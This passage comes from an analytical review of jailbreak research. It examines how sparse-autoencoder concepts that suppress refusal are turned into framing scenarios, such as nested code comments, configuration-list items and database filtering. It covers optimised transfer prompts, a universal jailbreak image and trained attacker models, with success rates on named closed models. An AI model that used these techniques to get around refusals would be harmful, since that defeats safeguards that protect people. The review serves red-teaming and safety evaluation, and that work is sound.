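| Question about the past | −2.1 |
| Paraphrase of a supposed fact | −1.5 |
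| Encyclopedia article | −1.3 |
| Minutes of a committee | −0.04 |
| Answer in two languages | −0.04 |

Only the villain's script and the police talk brought the mean score below zero, where the probe would predict compliance. After the LaTeX steering, the score was still 3.2.

The table also lists only scenarios with a negative effect, and Peng and colleagues don't say how many they tried, so readers can't tell how often a scenario's direction leaves the score unchanged or raises it.

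They also don't report a comparison with random directions, which matters because steering can weaken refusals by accident. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found that steering in a random direction could raise the rate of harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. The comparison is even more important here because all 50 chosen requests started with unusually high scores, which almost any disturbance might have lowered. The large effects probably reflect something about the scenarios, but the small ones could be noise.

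### Searching the concepts

The main search switches on one concept at a time. Concepts differ in how strongly they normally activate, by a factor of roughly 60 to 120 within a model, so adding the same amount of each would make some too strong and barely affect others. Peng and colleagues therefore set a separate strength s_i for each concept, equal to the 25th percentile of its activations on ordinary text, counting only the places where it is active. This is a fairly weak but natural activation.

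They added s_i d_i to the hidden state of every token in a harmful request, ran the remaining layers and read the new refusal score, r^(i)(x). The effect of concept i is the average change over N = 5,000 requests from BeaverTails:

Δ_i = (1/N) Σ_x [r^(i)(x) − r(x)].

A negative Δ_i means the concept suppresses refusal. Each trial takes little compute because the model doesn't write a reply and no judge has to grade one, so it is feasible to run 65,536 × 5,000 trials, or about 328 million.

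Most concepts changed the average refusal score by well under 1%. To be selected, a concept has to stand out from tens of thousands of others at similar natural strengths, a comparison that the preliminary test lacks. The concepts that reduced refusal most lowered the score by up to about 30% in Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, but only by about 2% in Qwen3.5-9B. The team kept the 0.1% of concepts with the most negative effects, about 66 per model.

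The ranking might change at other steering strengths. As Peng and colleagues increased the steering strength for each model's top 50 concepts, some of them first lowered the refusal score and then raised it again. They suggest that strong steering produces states unlike those that normally occur in the model. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) give the same risk as a reason to avoid steering. They instead copy values from the hidden states of a real prompt.

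An average can also hide concepts that work only on some kinds of request. If a concept lowered the score by 2 points on requests about hacking and raised it by 2 points on an equal number of requests about violence, its Δ_i would be zero and the search would discard it.

### Turning a concept into a scenario

A tester can't add a direction to the hidden state of a closed model, so the concept has to be expressed as text. For each concept, Peng and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the 25 tokens that the concept's direction makes most likely, the ten passages with the highest average activation, and the ten with the highest peak activation. Gemini described what the passages had in common, then wrote a scenario with a name, an explanation of what should trigger the concept, a description, and a sample prompt with a placeholder for the harmful request.

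The team ran the sample prompt through the target model to see whether it activated the original concept. The prompt passed if the concept's average activation ranked in the top 1,000 of all 65,536 concepts. If it failed, the team told Gemini which tokens had activated the concept and had it try again, normally for up to three attempts in all.

The resulting scenarios are often specific. One of Qwen's presents the request as a threat to the user's business or security, one of Llama's as filtering entries already in a database, and one of Ministral's as an item in a configuration list. A person making up jailbreaks might not have thought of the last two.

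However, the activation test is fairly weak. A prompt activates many concepts at once, so ranking in the top 1,000 shows that the intended concept is present but not that it matters most. The test also doesn't check whether the sample prompt lowers the refusal score. The library keeps only the name, trigger and description, which an attacker model later uses to write new prompts, and these may not activate the concept as well as the sample did.

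### Pairs that work better together

Two concepts can have a larger joint effect than their separate effects would suggest. To measure this, Peng and colleagues switched on both concepts i and j, read the score r^(i,j)(x), and subtracted the separate effects from the joint one:

Γ_ij = (1/N) Σ_x [r^(i,j)(x) − r(x)] − Δ_i − Δ_j.

Suppose a set of requests has an average refusal score of 8. One concept lowers it to 7 and another lowers it to 6, so Δ_i = −1 and Δ_j = −2. If the effects simply added up, both together would lower it to 5. If the score falls to 3 instead, the joint change is −5 and Γ_ij = −5 + 1 + 2 = −2, a negative value that indicates synergy. If the score fell only to 5.5, Γ_ij would be +0.5, meaning the concepts partly interfere with each other.

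The dictionary contains more than two billion possible pairs, so testing all of them isn't practical. In one case study on Llama, the team screened only the 300 pairs formed from the top 25 scenarios.

The Concept2Scenario experiments tested whether synergy inside the model carries over to written scenarios. For each of the three models, the researchers merged ten promising pairs and tried the merged scenarios with PAIR and Crescendo. They compared these with the stronger member of each pair alone, pairs chosen for the largest sum Δ_i + Δ_j, and random pairs. On the first query, the synergistic pairs had the highest ASR in all six combinations of model and attack, beating the best alternative by 2.5 to 5.6 points. Averaged over the full query budget, they led in five of the six. The exception was PAIR on Qwen, where the stronger member alone overtook them after the first query.

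The gain was much larger for one Llama pair, nested code comments and a task about web addresses. Merging them raised PAIR's first-turn success rate by 28.0 points over the stronger of the two alone. The final ASR rose by only 2.0 points because it was already close to 100%. Peng and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so the gains of 2.5 to 5.6 points are a better guide to what testers can expect. The benefit of merging is mostly that the attack needs fewer queries.

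### Results on three open-weight models

The main experiment ran the six attacks described earlier on each model, using scenarios found in that same model, so it tests whether the search finds useful scenarios, not whether they transfer to other models. The attacker model chose five scenarios per request for most attacks, three for Crescendo and one for DeepInception. The requests came from HarmBench and GuidedBench, another set of harmful requests.

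Peng and colleagues compared the results with those of the same attacks without scenarios, and with scenarios that Gemini 3.1 Pro had made up. Gemini wrote three lists of 50 scenarios, and the team averaged the results across the lists. The table gives averages over the six attacks.

| Benchmark and model | ASR without scenarios | Gain with made-up scenarios | Gain with discovered scenarios | Gain over control |
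|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuidedBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | −0.6 | +4.4 | 5.0 |
| GuidedBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0% | +12.9 | +18.2 | 5.3 |
| GuidedBench, Ministral-3-8B | 90.2% | +4.8 | +5.7 | 0.9 |
| HarmBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 24.7% | −0.9 | +2.8 | 3.7 |
| HarmBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 78.8% | +10.3 | +14.5 | 4.2 |
| HarmBench, Ministral-3-8B | 94.0% | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0.0 |

The 18.2 points on Llama are the headline result, but made-up scenarios already gave 12.9 of them. The search inside the model added 5.3.

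DeepInception accounts for much of the 18.2-point average gain over baseline on Llama. Its ASR on GuidedBench rose from 33.3% to 84.5% with discovered scenarios and to 81.2% with made-up ones. In both versions, the attacker model writes a new fiction for each request instead of reusing the fixed one, which probably explains most of the rise. Without DeepInception, the average gain over baseline falls to 11.5 points, but the gain over control is still 5.6 points.

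Qwen is a more informative case because it is harder to attack. It refused all 200 GuidedBench requests when asked plainly, while Llama refused 96% and Ministral 85.5%. Made-up scenarios slightly lowered the average ASR on Qwen, and discovered ones raised it, though not for every attack. On GuidedBench, discovered scenarios raised Tree-Attack's ASR from 28.2% to 43.0% but lowered PAIR's from 49.3% to 44.7%. Peng and colleagues point out that PAIR, which follows only one framing at a time, may settle on one that doesn't suit the request.

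Ministral is a poor test of whether a better list helps, because the plain attacks already succeeded more than 90% of the time on average, leaving almost no room for improvement.

Over all 36 combinations of model, benchmark and attack, the average ASR was 64.7% without scenarios, 69.5% with made-up ones and 72.6% with discovered ones. The discovered scenarios beat the made-up ones in 28 of the 36 combinations. The advantage is fairly consistent, but it is only about 3 points overall and 4 to 5 on the two models with room for ASR to rise.

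### Choosing the size of the list

These figures may be slightly too high. Peng and colleagues tried libraries of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 scenarios and reported the size that did best on the same two benchmarks. Picking the best of five results makes a method look better than it would on new requests. They did the same for the made-up scenarios, which should make the comparison fairer but doesn't correct either figure. The bias is probably small for Llama and Ministral, whose ASR hardly changed with library size, but it could be larger for Qwen, which did best with 40 scenarios and worse with 50.

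As a check, the team also chose the library size using 50 harmful requests from another set, XSTest, and then tested it on 50 requests from GuidedBench. Discovered scenarios reached an average ASR of 92.67% over the six attacks, compared with 86.00% for made-up ones. This gap of 6.7 points is at least as large as those in the main experiment.

This only partly answers the objection. Each attack ran once on each request, so the comparison rests on 300 attempts per method, with 278 successes for one and 258 for the other. The team had also used the same 50 GuidedBench requests in earlier experiments, so the requests were not entirely new to the method.

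### Does the refusal score pick better scenarios?

The made-up control doesn't rule out that the discovered scenarios work better just because they are more concrete, since Gemini wrote them after reading detailed evidence about each concept. Peng and colleagues ran a test that helps separate this explanation from the effect of the refusal score. They made scenarios from the concepts that lowered the score most, those that hardly changed it and those that raised it most. The average ASR was 72.6% for the concepts that lowered the score, 69.4% for those that hardly changed it and 68.0% for those that raised it.

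The groups rank in the order the theory predicts. The neutral group, at 69.4%, did almost as well as the made-up scenarios, at 69.5%. Starting from a concept in the dictionary therefore gives no advantage by itself, and the extra 3 points seem to come from choosing concepts that suppress refusal.

But the differences are small, and even scenarios built from concepts that promote refusal beat the plain attacks, which averaged 64.7%. If scenarios worked mainly by activating their concepts, these ones should have made the attacks less effective. More likely, most of the benefit comes from giving the attacker some framing, and the concept behind it makes a modest difference.

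The size of a concept's internal effect is also a poor predictor of the gain on GuidedBench across models. The best concepts lowered the refusal score by about 30% in Llama and only 2% in Qwen, yet the gain over control was about 5 points on both. The refusal scores come from separate probes, so the percentages may not be directly comparable.

### Would another autoencoder find the same concepts?

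The concepts an autoencoder learns may also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 concepts, shared only 30% of them. Autoencoders that use TopK, like Concept2Scenario's, were more sensitive to the starting values than an older design.

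Peng and colleagues compared the 50 strongest suppressors found with different autoencoders. Of the 50, 37 were the same after they changed the random seed, 38 after they changed the general training text, and 32 after they halved the dictionary to 32,768 concepts.

This is much better than 30%, but the two measures are different. Peng and colleagues matched concepts by hand, which leaves some room for judgement, and counted a pair if both descriptions referred to the same specific scenario, whether or not the underlying directions were similar. That is arguably the right standard for a list of scenarios, since the directions aren't used once the scenarios are written down.

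There is also reason to expect influential concepts to be more stable than most. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On average, a concept from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the others. The concepts that nearly always reappeared affected the model's predictions far more than those that rarely reappeared. The latter tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words, and they lay in a shared region of the hidden state that each autoencoder divided differently. Some of the 12 to 18 unmatched suppressors may likewise be the same information divided differently. Even so, a tester who relies on one autoencoder will probably miss some scenarios that another would have found.

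### The comparison with behavioural search

The made-up scenarios were not selected for how well they worked, so they are a fairly easy comparison. A tester without access to the model's internals could still try many scenarios and keep the ones that work. Peng and colleagues built such a behavioural search for Llama. They had a language model write 512 scenarios, tested each on 5,000 requests, and kept those with the highest ASR.

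Concept2Scenario and behavioural search performed about equally well. On GuidedBench, the average ASR was 92.2% with Concept2Scenario and 91.3% with behavioural search. On HarmBench, it was 93.3% and 93.7%. In the check with the library size chosen on XSTest, behavioural search reached 92.00%, two fewer successes out of 300 than Concept2Scenario. Both methods beat unselected scenarios by several points, so selecting scenarios well helps, but the selection doesn't have to rely on the model's internals.

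The methods differ in computing time, with Concept2Scenario taking 60.9 hours and behavioural search 1,060.6. Nearly all of Concept2Scenario's time went on training the autoencoder, measuring how strongly concepts normally activate and testing their effects. Behavioural search took 137.9 hours to rewrite requests to fit the scenarios and 922.7 hours to generate and grade replies.

The 94% saving depends on comparing Concept2Scenario with a search that tests every scenario on 5,000 requests. If the resources a search uses are proportional to the number of requests, testing each scenario on about 290 would use about as much as Concept2Scenario does. The standard error of each scenario's ASR would then be up to 3 points, instead of 0.7. That might be accurate enough to separate good scenarios from bad ones, especially if the search dropped the worst early and used its remaining queries on the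 rest. Peng and colleagues didn't test a smaller search, so the saving over a well-designed one could be much less than 94%.

For a closed model, Concept2Scenario has an advantage over running the behavioural search directly, because that search needed 2.56 million replies, which would be expensive to buy from a provider and likely to attract attention. But a tester could also run the behavioural search on an open-weight model and carry over the results. The two methods performed on par on Llama, which gives no reason to think that using internal signals would produce a better list.

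### What the causal claim covers

Peng and colleagues describe a jailbreak as a chain of three steps. The wrapped request activates certain concepts, the concepts change the refusal score, and the score affects whether the model refuses. Their causal evidence concerns the second step. When they switched concepts on and left everything else alone, the refusal score fell, which supports the claim that these concepts can lower it.

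The evidence for the rest of the chain is weaker. A sample prompt activates the intended concept to some degree, and scenarios from suppressing concepts work slightly better on average. Neither result shows that a particular scenario succeeds because of its concept. A request written as a bug report also activates many other concepts and changes what a natural reply would look like, and any of these effects could be why the model answers.

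A refusal score can also miss some of the ways jailbreaks work. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured two directions in Llama-3.1-8B, one for refusing and one for recognising harm. Successful jailbreaks that used a persona weakened the refusal direction but left the harm direction active. Successful PAIR prompts suppressed the harm direction but left the refusal direction active. Attacks that disguised the request as code suppressed both. If the same is true of scenarios, a search for low refusal scores might miss some that work by making a request look harmless.

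The refusal score might not miss many scenarios that hide the harm, because hiding the harm should often lower that score too. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that suppressing a model's harm concepts weakened its refusal concepts much more than suppressing random ones did. They also suppressed the refusal concepts and used a classifier to check the model's replies for harmful content, whereas Concept2Scenario's steering tests measure only the refusal score.

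The reason a jailbreak works may also differ from one prompt to the next. Kumar and Ahuja looked for the smallest set of internal changes that would make a model refuse a jailbreak it had answered. On a Llama chat model, their method needed six changes on average, each to one concept at one token. Earlier methods, which choose all their concepts at once and so ignore how the concepts interact, generally failed even after 20 changes. A concept's average effect over 5,000 plain requests may therefore explain little about why a particular prompt worked.

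In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) came closer to explaining written scenarios. They divided roleplay prompts into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations of including or omitting each part. A part that had little effect alone could have a large one when the others were present, which is another reason to be careful with effects measured on plain requests, such as Δ_i. When they reversed some of the internal changes the roleplay had caused, the model went back to refusing.

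The equivalent test for Concept2Scenario would start with a prompt that has worked, turn off the concept behind its scenario, and check whether the model refuses again. Peng and colleagues report no such test.

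## Trials on closed models of what was found on open ones

The results so far come from testing each of Concept2Scenario's lists only on the model it came from. The lists would be far more useful if they also worked on closed models, where outsiders can't search the internal states. Peng and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Other researchers have tried optimised prompts, images and trained attacker models on closed models, which gives some idea of how scenarios compare with the alternatives.

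### Three lists on three closed models

Peng and colleagues used two of their six attacks, PAIR and Tree-Attack. They ran each attack in its plain form, again with scenarios that Gemini 3.1 Pro made up, and again with the scenarios discovered in Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, with the change from the plain attack in brackets.

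| Scenarios | GPT-5, PAIR | GPT-5, Tree-Attack | Claude, PAIR | Claude, Tree-Attack | Gemini, PAIR | Gemini, Tree-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 14.0 | 75.5 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 64.0 |
| Made up | 15.0 (−6.5) | 6.0 (−8.0) | 68.0 (−7.5) | 35.5 (−27.0) | 66.0 (−8.5) | 54.0 (−10.0) |
| From Qwen | 10.0 (−11.5) | 14.0 (0.0) | 82.0 (+6.5) | 74.0 (+11.5) | 78.5 (+4.0) | 69.5 (+5.5) |
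| From Llama | 15.5 (−6.0) | 12.5 (−1.5) | 89.0 (+13.5) | 84.0 (+21.5) | 83.5 (+9.0) | 72.5 (+8.5) |
| From Ministral | 49.0 (+27.5) | 22.0 (+8.0) | 81.5 (+6.0) | 65.5 (+3.0) | 83.0 (+8.5) | 56.5 (−7.5) |

Compared with the plain attacks, the discovered scenarios raised the ASR in 13 of the 18 cases, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in four. The average gain was 5.9 points. Compared with the made-up scenarios, they produced a higher ASR in 17 of the 18 cases, and the average gain was 17.2 points.

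Peng and colleagues don't state how many requests or runs these figures cover. The figures are all multiples of 0.5, as they would be if each came from a single run on 200 requests, while the three-run averages in their main experiment often aren't. If there was only one run, changes of a few points could easily be due to chance. Five of the 18 changes are larger than 10 points, and four of those are increases.

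The targets also differed in difficulty. Plain PAIR succeeded on about three-quarters of the requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but on only 21.5% of those to GPT-5. The lists' average gain over baseline was 10.3 points on Claude, 4.7 on Gemini and 2.8 on GPT-5, where a tester would most need the help.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

The gain over control is almost three times the gain over baseline because the made-up scenarios lowered the ASR. It fell in all six columns, by about 11 points on average.

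A poor list can make a capable attacker model do worse than it would with no list. In a plain attack, the model can invent any framing it likes. When Peng and colleagues give it a list, they tell it to work only with the scenarios it has picked from that list. The list gives the model ideas but also prevents it from trying others.

Tree-Attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had an attack success rate of 65.5% with Ministral's scenarios. That was 30 points higher than with made-up scenarios but only 3 points higher than with none.

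A tester deciding whether to use a list of scenarios at all needs the gain over baseline, while a researcher asking whether the search found better scenarios than a language model can invent needs the gain over control. On the open-weight Llama, the gain over baseline made the search look better than it was, because almost any scenario helped. On the closed models, the gain over control makes the search look better than it was.

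The control was also fairly easy to beat. The instructions to Gemini called for a wide variety of tricks and listed familiar kinds, such as role play and impersonating an authority. Companies have probably trained their models against many of these. The discovered scenarios are more specific and less familiar, which could help them get past refusals whether or not the underlying concepts affect refusal.

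Peng and colleagues had two better comparisons on open-weight models: scenarios from concepts that hardly changed the refusal score, and scenarios from a behavioural search. They report neither comparison for the closed models. The closed-model results therefore support using these particular lists, but they don't show that a tester needs a model's internal signals to make a good list.

### Choosing the best source

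The most impressive result, which Peng and colleagues single out, is that Ministral's scenarios raised PAIR's attack success rate on GPT-5 by 27.5 points. In the same test, Llama's scenarios lowered it by 6.0 points and Qwen's lowered it by 11.5. The average over the three sources is a gain of 3.3 points.

Across the whole table, using the best source in each column gives an average gain of 14.7 points over baseline, while using the worst gives an average loss of 1.2. A tester who must choose one source in advance would gain an average of 7.6 points with Ministral's list, 7.5 with Llama's and 2.7 with Qwen's.

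The best result is still useful if the tester can identify the best source with few queries. The tester could try each list on 20 requests and keep the one that does best. At the rates in the table, PAIR on GPT-5 would succeed on about ten of the 20 with Ministral's list, three with Llama's and two with Qwen's, so the right choice would usually be obvious. With PAIR on Gemini 3 Flash, the trial would often not show whether Llama's list or Ministral's is better, but their rates are only half a point apart, so choosing the wrong one would make little difference. The trial queries should count towards the budget, and the tester should measure the final ASR on different requests.

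Without such a trial, there is no obvious rule for choosing a source. Xiong and colleagues concluded in *TROJail* that training an attacker on a model that is harder to attack makes the attacker more general. Here, Qwen was the hardest of the three open-weight models to attack, but its list gained least on the closed models. The list that did best on GPT-5 came from Ministral, the easiest to attack. Three lists are too few to settle whether harder models make better sources, and a list of scenarios may behave differently from a trained attacker.

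### Shared weaknesses or separate ones?

Peng and colleagues take the closed-model results as a sign that model families share some weaknesses, but another of their findings suggests otherwise. They took the 100 strongest scenarios from each open-weight model and looked at the kinds of text that most activated the underlying concepts, using SlimPajama, a large collection of web pages, code, books and academic sources.

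The profiles were very different. C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, was the most common source for 86% of Qwen's scenarios, and academic text hardly appeared. GitHub, a site for sharing code, was the most common source for 96% of Ministral's. Llama's sources were more mixed. When Peng and colleagues counted the two most common sources for each scenario, C4 appeared for 74%, GitHub for 34%, Wikipedia for 12% and the research archive arXiv for 10%. They conclude that testers should tailor scenarios to the target instead of using one pool for every model.

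These two conclusions are compatible if different pairs of models share different weaknesses, though there may be no weakness common to all of them. GPT-5 might share a weakness for code-like formats with Ministral but have little in common with Qwen. The results on GPT-5 fit this idea, because only Ministral's list raised the ASR there. On Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama's list raised it most.

The profiles may also exaggerate the differences. They record where a concept's typical texts come from, but not why the scenario weakens refusal. The texts behind Llama's database-filtering scenario and Ministral's configuration-list scenario look different, but both scenarios may work by making the request look like data to process instead of a question to answer.

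Trying each open-weight model's list on the other two models would help decide between these readings and would need no access to a closed service, but Peng and colleagues report no such test. If each model were most vulnerable to its own list, that would support tailoring, while if the three lists did about equally well on all three models, the weaknesses would be largely shared.

The advice to tailor scenarios is hard to follow on a closed model, since an outsider can't measure its profile. In practice, it means preparing lists of scenarios from several sources and trying them all.

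### Two merged scenarios

Peng and colleagues also took two merged scenarios from their case study on Llama and tried each alone on closed models. One combines nested code comments with a task about web addresses, and its ASR was 36.0% on GPT-5 and 14.0% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The other is a fictional dialogue set in a course, and its ASR was 24.0% on GPT-5 and 2.0% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

They give no baseline for this test and don't name the attack, although they used PAIR for the corresponding test on Llama. If they also used PAIR here, the code-comment scenario did better on GPT-5 than plain PAIR (21.5%) or Llama's whole list (15.5%). But on Claude Haiku 4.5, both merged scenarios did far worse than plain PAIR (75.5%).

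Claude is a much easier target than the other model when the attacker can choose its framing, but a much harder one when the attacker has to use either of these two framings. A single scenario is therefore a poor way to rank models by safety, and a tester who tests a target with only the one or two best scenarios from a source risks missing most of the target's weaknesses.

The test also doesn't show whether the synergy between concepts carries over to GPT-5. Peng and colleagues chose these pairs because the two concepts worked well together in Llama. To show the same effect in GPT-5, they would have to try each concept separately on that model.

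### Prompts optimised on a stand-in

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, reused prompts word for word on nine closed models. They began with 169 prompts written by a language model, each for a different combination of harm, field (such as finance or medicine) and attack type. Putting the request in a scenario is only one of their nine attack types, so their results concern jailbreaks in general.

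Wu and colleagues then improved each prompt on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model. Before a model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The team adjusted some of these numbers directly in order to raise a score L, which is the average log-probability of a few compliant openings minus that of a few refusing ones, with a penalty for moving far from the original prompt. They ran two versions of the search, with the objectives

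O₋ = L − λε‖∇L‖ and O₊ = L + λε‖∇L‖.

Here ‖∇L‖ is the size of the gradient, or how fast the score changes when the embeddings change slightly, and λ and ε are constants that set how much the gradient counts. Maximising O₋ favours prompts whose score is high and stable. Maximising O₊ favours prompts in steep areas, where a small change may move the model between refusing and complying. The team then replaced each adjusted embedding with the nearest real token, so that they could send the text to other models. In one check, this lowered the ASR by 6.9 points on average.

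| Model | ASR, stable prompts (O₋) | ASR, steep prompts (O₊) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (source) | 71.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.5% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.9% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.4% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.2% | 56.8% |

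The attack success rate, averaged over the two searches, was 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 and 32.9% on GPT-5.1. The stable prompts beat the steep ones by 23 points on Qwen, the source model, but the steep ones did better on every other model, by an average of 13 points on the closed ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the stable prompts fit peculiarities of Qwen, though they didn't test this. If the same is true of scenarios, ranking them by their success on the source model would put some that transfer poorly at the top.

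It is harder to say how much the optimisation helped on closed models, because Wu and colleagues give no results there for the original prompts. On 36 other open-weight models, the original prompts had an average ASR of about 22% and the optimised ones about 46%, so changes made on Qwen clearly helped on models that were not used in the search. The gain on closed models could be similar, smaller or nil.

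Two other features of the test make the closed-model figures hard to interpret. The judge read only the reply, so it could count an unsafe reply that didn't answer the request. A provider's filters may also have stopped some prompts that the model would have answered.

### An image that worked on small models

Many chat models also accept images. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a single image that would make a model answer almost any harmful request sent with it. They optimised the image on Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open-weight model. Their method, UltraBreak, randomly rotates, moves and rescales the image during the search and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. It also rewards replies with roughly the right meaning rather than requiring exact words. These techniques make the image less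 dependent on the details of one model.

These constraints involved a trade-off like the one in *JailBound*. They lowered the image's ASR on the source model from 89.8% to 81.6%, but raised its average ASR on four other open-weight models from 52.0% to 71.8%.

The image was less effective on closed models. On GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, the average ASR rose from 20.0% with no attack to 32.3%. On GPT-5 it rose from 24% to 26%, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 30% to 20%. All the percentages for these last two models are even, which fits a set of 50 requests. If so, the rise on GPT-5 was one extra success.

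Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests so that providers wouldn't block their accounts. This probably explains why, even without an attack, GPT-5 answered 24% of the requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 30%. It also means the test may miss an effect on more harmful requests.

They attribute the poor results to the difference in size between source and target. In a smaller experiment with open-weight Qwen models, transfer generally improved with a larger source and got worse with a larger target. It covered only one model family, with two source sizes and three target sizes, so it doesn't rule out better safety training as the reason GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted.

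### Trained attackers on unfamiliar targets

Trained attackers have achieved some of the highest success rates on closed models. In September 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that its attackers had success rates of 78% on GPT-5-main, 92% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 90% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The GPT-5-main figure is well above the 49.0% that PAIR reached on GPT-5 with Ministral's scenarios, though the tests are not directly comparable.

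Success rates like these are evidence of transfer only to the extent that the attackers learned on other models. An attacker that trains by querying the target can learn weaknesses specific to it, so its success shows how vulnerable the target is but not whether other models share those weaknesses. Even an attacker trained on other models may succeed because it adapts well to the target, rather than because the models share weaknesses.

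Research on prompt injection helps distinguish an attacker's skill from the prompts it writes. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained mainly for prompt injection, not for overcoming refusals. The team trained an early version against nine models at once, then replayed the attacks that had worked on each model against the other eight. The replayed attacks didn't always work, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

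Training the attacker against varied targets seems to help with this. When Wallace and colleagues used only one target, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Testers may therefore do best to run the attacker itself on a new model, as long as it can query that model. Reusing its past successful attacks would take less work but would probably miss more of the scenarios in which the model stops refusing.

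That advantage can disappear if the developer trains the new model on the attacker's attacks. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In one set of injection tests on that model, GPT-Red's attack success rate was below 4%, even though it could query the model and revise its attacks.

### Capability as a rival explanation

An attack may also work on both the source model and the target model simply because the attacker model is more capable than either. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, using more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They fine-tuned 22 open-weight models to stop refusing, so that the models would agree to act as attackers. They ran four attacks, including PAIR, Tree-Attack and Crescendo, on 50 harmful requests per pair, with up to 25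 attempts per request.

They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's average attack success rate (ASR) rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The highest ASR that any attacker achieved against a target declined slowly as the target's score approached the best attacker's, then fell quickly once the target's score was higher.

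Panfilov and colleagues predicted the ASR for a given pair from the capability gap between attacker and target. They converted success rates to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), so an ASR of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 10% becomes −2.2. They then fitted a straight line for each target. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve, so a given change in the gap changes the ASR most near 50% and least near 0% or 100%.

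Four early Llama models resisted much better than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues take this as a sign that heavy safety training can protect a model for longer. The exception also shows why the curve is hard to interpret, since newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, and a correlation with test scores can't fully separate the two.

The capability gap could explain much of what looks like transfer, especially when a strong attacker is free to adapt, but it can't explain the differences between Peng and colleagues' lists. With the same attack (PAIR) and the same target (GPT-5), ASR ranged from 10.0% with Qwen's scenarios to 49.0% with Ministral's. If that difference is real, the content of the list must matter. The gap also doesn't explain why Ministral's list worked best on GPT-5 and Llama's worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5.

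*JailBound* tests this differently, with prompts that don't change during the attack. Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful replies more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (47.5% compared with 36.2%, averaged over the two searches), and GPT-5.1 slightly more often than GPT-4.1 (32.9% compared with 29.5%). These results don't fit a simple capability explanation, which would predict fewer harmful replies from a company's newer models. UltraBreak's results fit it better, since its image helped on the small closed models and not on the large ones.

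### How current the targets were

Capability also matters because many of these closed targets were small or already out of date. By July 2026, when Peng and colleagues published their results, OpenAI had moved on from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash belong to their companies' lines of smaller, faster models. Claude 3 Haiku, one of UltraBreak's targets, dates from 2024, and GPT-4.1-nano was the smallest model in its series. The strongest closed models in these refusal tests are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025.

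In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on newer models, but for prompt injection. In September 2026, they tested an attacker with only 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, on six models it had not trained against. They had trained it against a series of three OpenAI models ending with GPT-5.6-Terra. The attacker wrote ten injections for each task, and the table shows how often a single injection succeeded and how often at least one of the ten did.

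| Target | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 71.4% | 95.4% |

Before training, the same attacker had failed completely on five of these models and almost completely on Muse-Spark-1.2, so the training helped on unfamiliar targets. After training, it did slightly better on GPT-6-Luna than on GPT-5.6-Terra itself, where it succeeded in 45.0% of cases within ten attempts. This also counts against a simple version of the capability explanation, because a very small model with the right training could attack much more capable ones.

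This result doesn't show whether attacks carry over from open to closed models, because the attacker had learned by querying OpenAI's closed ones. Its success also depended partly on how familiar the tasks were, since Yin and colleagues had trained it only on GitHub tasks. On GPT-6-Luna, it succeeded within ten attempts in 80.0% of GitHub cases, 47.0% of daily-life cases and 15.0% of shopping cases. On DeepSeek's model, it succeeded in at least 94% of cases in all three areas, so how well it handled new tasks depended on the model it was attacking.

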